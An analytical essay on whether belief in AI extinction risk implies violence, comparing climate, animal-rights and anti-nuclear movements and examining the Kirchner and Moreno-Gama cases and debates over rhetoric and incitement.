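In his 2021 book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, the Swedish scholar and activist Andreas Malm calls the puzzle "Lanchester's paradox". He argues that activists believe in the crisis but are mistakenly committed to nonviolence. According to *A Coal Mine for Every Wildfire* (Butler 2021), Malm sees their restraint as part of a wider failure to act on climate change. Malm wants the movement to accept property destruction, which counts as private violence under the definition used here, but he thinks terrorism would be "catastrophic for the movement". In a review of the book, the political theorist Chris Armstrong reads this as a judgment about strategy more than morality.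 So even an advocate of sabotage who sincerely expects disaster rejects attacks on people because he thinks they would backfire.

Battistoni (2022), in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, objects that Malm answers the easy question of whether the stakes could justify drastic action. She writes that "faced with extinction, nearly everyone turns out to be a consequentialist". In her view, Malm needed to show that sabotage would lead governments to cut emissions, and governments have been quicker to suppress movements than to close pipelines. She thinks the threat of long prison sentences explains the paradox at least as well as complacency does.

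She also describes people whose convictions did lead them to violence. The Weather Underground, a faction of the American student movement against the Vietnam War, claimed responsibility for about 25 bombings. Its leader Mark Rudd later said he had been aware of the war every second for ten years. But the student organization it came from had an estimated 100,000 members at its peak, and most of them sincerely opposed the war without ever bombing anything.

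Most climate activists don't believe violence would work, and many also think it is wrong. Their case for restraint is weaker than that of AI safety advocates in one way, because even a small cut in emissions helps, whereas stopping one AI project achieves almost nothing. If restraint doesn't show that climate activists are insincere, it is even weaker evidence that people who worry about AI are.

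### Ethical vegans

US slaughterhouses killed about ten billion land animals in 2022. If animals have rights like those of humans, killing on this scale looks like a reason for something close to civil war. According to what philosophers call the *militancy objection* to animal rights, such a war would be absurd, so animals can't have those rights.

Hereth (2021), in *Animal Rights Pacifism*, replies that defensive killing is wrong in general. Hereth argues that if people aren't sure whether someone has lost the right not to be killed, they should assume they still have it. A pacifist can therefore fully believe in animal rights and never hurt a farmer.

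Müller and Spang, in *If animals have rights, why not bomb slaughterhouses?*, find pacifism unsatisfying because refusing violence allows much worse violence against animals. They think the better reason for restraint is that attacks usually backfire. Large industries have survived many shocks by adapting to them. When Brexit left British slaughterhouses short of workers, for example, the government issued special visas to bring more in. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a violent campaign against an animal-testing company led to new police surveillance and a US law that made it possible to punish animal rights activism as terrorism.

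Müller and Spang allow exceptions. They think it would be fine to knock out someone who was about to burn down a building with 10,000 chickens inside, if nothing else would stop that person. They also think violence might work for an activist who had an army and enough influence to prevent a political backlash, but it would be unnecessary because anyone with that much power could have brought about change peacefully.

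The usual restraint of animal rights activists has been described as possibly "the internally conflicted non-violence of a would-be militant". Such a person is drawn to violence but has reasons not to act on it. The same may be true of some people who worry about AI, and feeling torn is a sign that they take the danger seriously.

Vegans can also show their sincerity by avoiding meat, which is a fair test because it is easy for many people, harms nobody, and directly reduces their part in what they condemn. Someone who says that killing chickens violates the animals' rights and then orders chicken for lunch gives good evidence that they don't mean it or have very weak willpower. AI safety advocates usually have no equally simple way to live by their belief, because giving up chatbots wouldn't protect them or anyone else from superintelligence.

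### People who feared nuclear war

After 1945, millions of people believed that a nuclear war might kill them. Almost none attacked anyone over it, and most took no peaceful action either. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. In local surveys in the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

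Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing." They told pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, but didn't write to politicians, join organizations or sign petitions. She compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying. The friend understood the diagnosis, believed that nothing she did could change the odds, and got on with her life.

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske found no evidence that people expected their actions to make a difference. Most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, and she warned psychologists not to insist that nuclear war should be different from other political issues. The people in these surveys doubted the effectiveness of almost everything they could do, including violence. Not signing a petition is therefore also weak evidence of disbelief, because a person may not think signing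 will help, even though it is easy and harmless.

The comparison fits the general public better than AI safety advocates. Most of the Americans who told pollsters in September 2026 that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival have probably done nothing about it, and their inaction is as ordinary as it was in the 1980s. The advocates do act, and they think some political action could work.

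The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a closer match for them. In the late 1940s he thought Western governments should be prepared to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. In 1961, aged 89, he spent a week in prison for encouraging civil disobedience against nuclear weapons. He was willing to support force by states and to break the law himself, but he didn't take up private violence. It would be strange to conclude from this that he wasn't afraid of nuclear weapons.

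## Whether warnings of extinction lead people to violence

Garry Tan could be right that the ideology ends in violence even if the inference is a bad argument, because frightened or angry people can still act on bad arguments. Checking his prediction requires evidence about what people do after they hear the warnings.

Most of the public debate on this question is about two men, one who disappeared before doing anything to an AI company and one who has pleaded not guilty.

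### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner co-founded Stop AI in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter. Both had been involved in PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, as saying "I kicked them out". They wanted to protest by breaking the law, which PauseAI rejects. Stop AI's members blocked the doors of an OpenAI office and went to jail for it, but the group ruled out violence.

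In the autumn of 2025 Kirchner fell out with the other members. He preferred gloomy messages, while Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, wanted to tell people that a better future was still possible. Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall after a disagreement about a protest and an attempt to access the group's money. According to Futurism, one of the last things he told Hall was that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner was also exasperated by the movement's slow progress.

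On November 21, members of Stop AI found Kirchner's apartment unlocked and empty and warned the large AI companies. The same day, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports.

Stop AI was less definite in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, saying that he might be a danger to himself or others but that it knew of no specific threat. The police circulated an internal alert describing him as armed and dangerous. His former colleagues thought he was probably hiding somewhere, hurt and embarrassed, and worried more about his health than about public safety. He was still missing in April 2026.

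The evidence against Kirchner is therefore an alleged assault on a fellow activist and second-hand reports of a threat. If his colleagues remember his words correctly, he had given up on nonviolence, which is what critics of the movement predict. But he had been organizing peaceful protests against AI since at least February 2024. His belief in the danger doesn't explain why he changed his mind in the autumn of 2025, when he had just quarrelled with his friends and lost his place in the group he founded.

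### Daniel Moreno-Gama

The attack on Altman's home took place on April 10, 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb that set a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

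The police say they found a three-part document on him. The first part, "Your Last Warning", stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in case Altman survived.

In the first part, Moreno-Gama also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". The message he wanted to prove sincere was a call for violence. So although he sounds as if he was applying the sincerity test to himself, he wasn't claiming that everyone who expects extinction has to attack somebody. His reasoning doesn't apply to a campaigner who asks for a treaty, because that campaigner hasn't urged anyone to commit violence.

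If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he evidently believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction and connected that belief to the attack. The document is the best evidence so far that the belief can play a part in violence. It doesn't show how large a part the belief played in this attack, and his lawyers and the prosecutors give very different accounts of that.

Diamond Ward, the public defender for the suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home, attributed the attack to an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said that he is autistic, AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* reports, but autism is not a mental illness and would not by itself explain an attack. Newsday (2026) reports that his parents said he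 had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. It also reports Ward's statement that he had publicly called for "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

At the suspect's bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan said that he had planned the attack for weeks, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Ward replied that the suspect had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis, and that the prosecution wasn't yet entitled to more. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the suspect might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

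Both accounts could be right, because people with severe mental illness can make plans, and the ideas they encounter can affect whom they blame. Extremism and mental illness often occur together in people who act alone. In 2015, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with members of terrorist groups and found a history of mental illness in about 32% of the lone attackers and 3% of the group members.

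Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a July 8 hearing where the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion. In California, diversion lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage, though Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

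In April, federal prosecutors left the defendant's motive open. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) quotes US Attorney Craig Missakian as promising to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have been a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). An accomplice would make it harder to explain the attack by one man's illness, but the phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

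### What he did in the movement

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both protest groups. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). A message from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

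Stop AI says that he also joined its online forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Critics can reasonably point out that he spent two years among people who talked about extinction. But people there who shared his fear also told him that violence was out of the question. Their rule kept talk of violence off the forum but evidently didn't change his mind. It may even have left him with nobody to argue with, although that is speculation, and a forum that allowed people to discuss killing executives would probably have been much worse.

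The warnings alone don't easily explain the timing of the attack, since he had been hearing them for about two years. His psychiatric treatment began about two months before the attack. A long New Yorker investigation of Altman, published only days before the attack, may also have influenced him, but it can't have given him the idea if the prosecutors are right that he planned for weeks.

### Attacks with other motives

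Other incidents often appear in the same lists as these two, which makes a violent movement of people who fear extinction look larger than the evidence supports. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebomb, but we can't attribute it to extinction warnings without knowing the motive. The shots at an Indianapolis councillor's home seem to have stemmed from a local dispute over a datacenter, and people oppose datacenters over water, noise and electricity bills without having any view on whether AI will cause human extinction.

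Protests are just as easy to misread. In July 2026, two groups put body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters, next to a banner naming children killed by an American bomb in Iran. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the groups were protesting against the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and that the bags were not a threat and had nothing to do with extinction.

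Dellinger also cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives across Silicon Valley were afraid for their lives. Their fear is understandable after April, but it doesn't show how many people threaten them or why. Even an exact count would include people who have lost a job, oppose a war or hate billionaires, as well as people who expect extinction. Testing Tan's prediction would require sorting the threats by motive.

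### Why two cases show so little

If ten million Americans seriously expect AI to cause extinction, and both Kirchner and Moreno-Gama turned violent because of that belief, then one in five million people who hold it would have turned violent because of it. Ten million is a small fraction of the number who tell pollsters that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival.

Even this figure would be very uncertain, because a rate based on two cases could easily be due to chance. One more attack by a believer would raise the estimate by half. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 41 million to one in 1.4 million.

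The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. A rate of one in five million would be alarming if similar people who didn't expect extinction were never violent, and reassuring if they were violent more often. The people compared need to be alike in other ways, so someone studying Moreno-Gama's case would want to compare him with other young men in a mental health crisis, some of whom had heard that AI would kill everyone and some of whom hadn't.

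Researchers can't tell from attacks on AI companies alone whether extinction warnings increase the total amount of violence. Anyone who attacks an AI executive probably has a grievance about AI, just as anyone who attacks an abortion clinic probably opposes abortion. This would be true even if the belief had affected only their choice of target. Researchers would also have to know whether the attackers would otherwise have hurt someone else or nobody.

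If warnings of extinction only led people who were already violent to target AI executives, Altman and the others would still be in more danger than before, but the claim that the ideology creates terrorists would be weaker.

A poll could ask people both how likely they think extinction is and whether they would approve of attacks on AI companies. But respondents who don't pay attention could make support for attacks look higher than it is. If 5% of respondents chose at random between yes and no, 2.5% would seem to support attacks even if nobody did. Among about 260 million American adults, that would overstate support by 6.5 million people.

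In 2022 Sean Westwood and colleagues found that careless answers and vague questions had led surveys to greatly exaggerate Americans' support for partisan violence. Their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% for earlier estimates. Careless answers had also made the link between support for violence and its supposed causes look four times as strong as it was. A survey that found AI "doomers" unusually supportive of violence could easily be wrong for the same reasons.

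Approving of an attack in a survey is very different from carrying one out. It would still be useful to know whether people who think extinction is likely are also more likely to approve of violence, since a movement whose members approved of attacks would be less likely to discourage someone like Moreno-Gama than one whose members were horrified by them. Most of the public argument has relied on two cases instead of that evidence.

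### Blaming the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if prominent people's constant predictions of doom drive someone to do something extreme. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She said explicitly that Elmore, for example, has never advocated it. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, has also blamed apocalyptic rhetoric.

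Critics had made much the same argument after Kirchner's disappearance. Techdirt urged people to confront the social pressures that "turn abstract fears of technology into real-world threats". The attack on Altman's home came less than five months later, and Weiss-Blatt can fairly say that there had been a warning sign.

Her account of how it happens is also plausible. Someone who is already unwell may take "we are close to midnight" much more literally than the person who first said it. Many people who hear the warnings can't do much about AI, and fear and helplessness could push a few of them to do something desperate. But this is only a reason to look for evidence of such an effect, and the same reasoning would lead us to expect at least an occasional attack from almost any movement with millions of frightened sympathizers.

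Blaming only the campaigners is also odd, since Altman has given similar warnings himself. Hours after the attack he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes industry researchers who think their own field is racing ahead while safety falls behind. If hearing that AI may kill everyone radicalizes people, they can hear it from the companies too, and a warning from someone building the technology may well be more frightening than one from a campaigner.

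Yudkowsky and Zvi reply that people can't let rare attackers decide whether they may speak about a real danger. If one violent believer were enough to make a warning irresponsible, nobody could warn about anything serious, because any large audience includes a few people who might do something terrible. That standard would also give any attacker a veto over other people's speech, including someone who staged an attack to discredit a cause.

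Staying silent about extinction could do far more harm than speaking if the warnings are right, and the remedy for a mistaken warning is to show people where the mistake is. So Weiss-Blatt's case is strongest on how people talk about extinction, rather than on whether they should mention it at all. Yudkowsky and Zvi's reply still allows much of that criticism, because someone can defend a warning and also admit that its wording was reckless.

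Zvi distinguishes between stating the danger and calling AI developers murderers. Research on other subjects provides some evidence that such choices of wording matter. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with either mild violent metaphors or neutral language. The violent metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities.

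Those experiments measured attitudes rather than behavior, and the metaphor they used, about fighting for jobs, differs from an accusation of murder. They still suggest that the people most likely to respond to violent language are the ones a speaker should worry about most, and that an average listener's reaction may be a poor guide to the risk.

A warning can lead listeners to accuse someone even when the speaker doesn't. "If they build it, your children will die" doesn't accuse anyone of a crime, but many parents would infer that the builders are committing one. Speakers can reduce that risk by being accurate about how uncertain they are. If the estimate is 10% within ten years, people still have time to vote and argue, and the forecast may be wrong. A listener who comes away thinking that death is certain by next summer would see the situation as much more desperate. A speaker who expects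 death by next summer can't honestly soften the forecast, but can still explain why an attack wouldn't help.

### Blaming the people who don't listen

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people can easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. In his view, they objected to how employers were introducing machinery and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thinks ignoring today's critics could feed resentment in the same way, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

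Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack, "to give people something other than violence to do". The "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on July 11 gave frightened people a peaceful way to act. But peaceful protest can eventually disappoint the people who take part. Kirchner helped to found a protest group and, by his colleagues' account, still ended up rejecting nonviolence.

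Some researchers on extremism also point to the industry's habit of describing its technology as inevitable. An executive who says that AI may be catastrophic and that nobody can stop it is telling frightened people that laws and elections are useless. Like an activist's despair, this message discourages people from using the main practical alternative to violence, without making violence any more likely to work. Events in 2026 also contradict the claim that nobody can stop AI, since companies paused some of their work and governments discussed restrictions.

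Nobody has shown that talk of inevitability caused either case, and blaming executives for the attack on one of them would require at least as much evidence as blaming campaigners does. Either side can claim at most that words could plausibly have led to violence. The two messages may also have a combined effect, since a person who believes activists that AI is dangerous and executives that it can't be stopped has less reason for hope than either group intended.

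### Taunts as incitement

Yudkowsky argues that critics who taunt safety advocates for their restraint could themselves encourage violence. If they keep telling believers that sincere people would attack AI companies, one of the believers may eventually agree. A warning about extinction doesn't specify how to respond, and nearly everyone who gives one adds that violence is wrong. Critics who tell believers to "have the courage of your convictions" imply that the belief requires violence, which the advocates deny, and they use shame to press the point.

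The complaint against Moreno-Gama contains nothing about taunts. His alleged remark about being "fully sincere" makes the charge sound convincing, because he too seems to have thought that violence would prove his sincerity, but he was writing about his own calls for others to kill. Most of the posts in Zvi's collection appeared after the attack, so they can't have influenced him. He might have seen older ones, since critics have been making the same point since 2023.

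Anyone who thinks extinction warnings can radicalize people without calling for violence should find it at least as plausible that taunts can. Yudkowsky, in turn, can't demand strict proof that warnings cause attacks and then accept a guess about taunts, since both claims are guesses on the present evidence.

Critics would lose much less by dropping their taunts than people who think AI may cause extinction would by dropping their warnings, because nobody can warn of extinction without mentioning it. A critic who doubts these people's sincerity can ask whether they have turned down money, made a bet or cancelled a subscription. The critic can also say everything worth saying about the danger of AI without telling a frightened stranger that a brave person would be violent.
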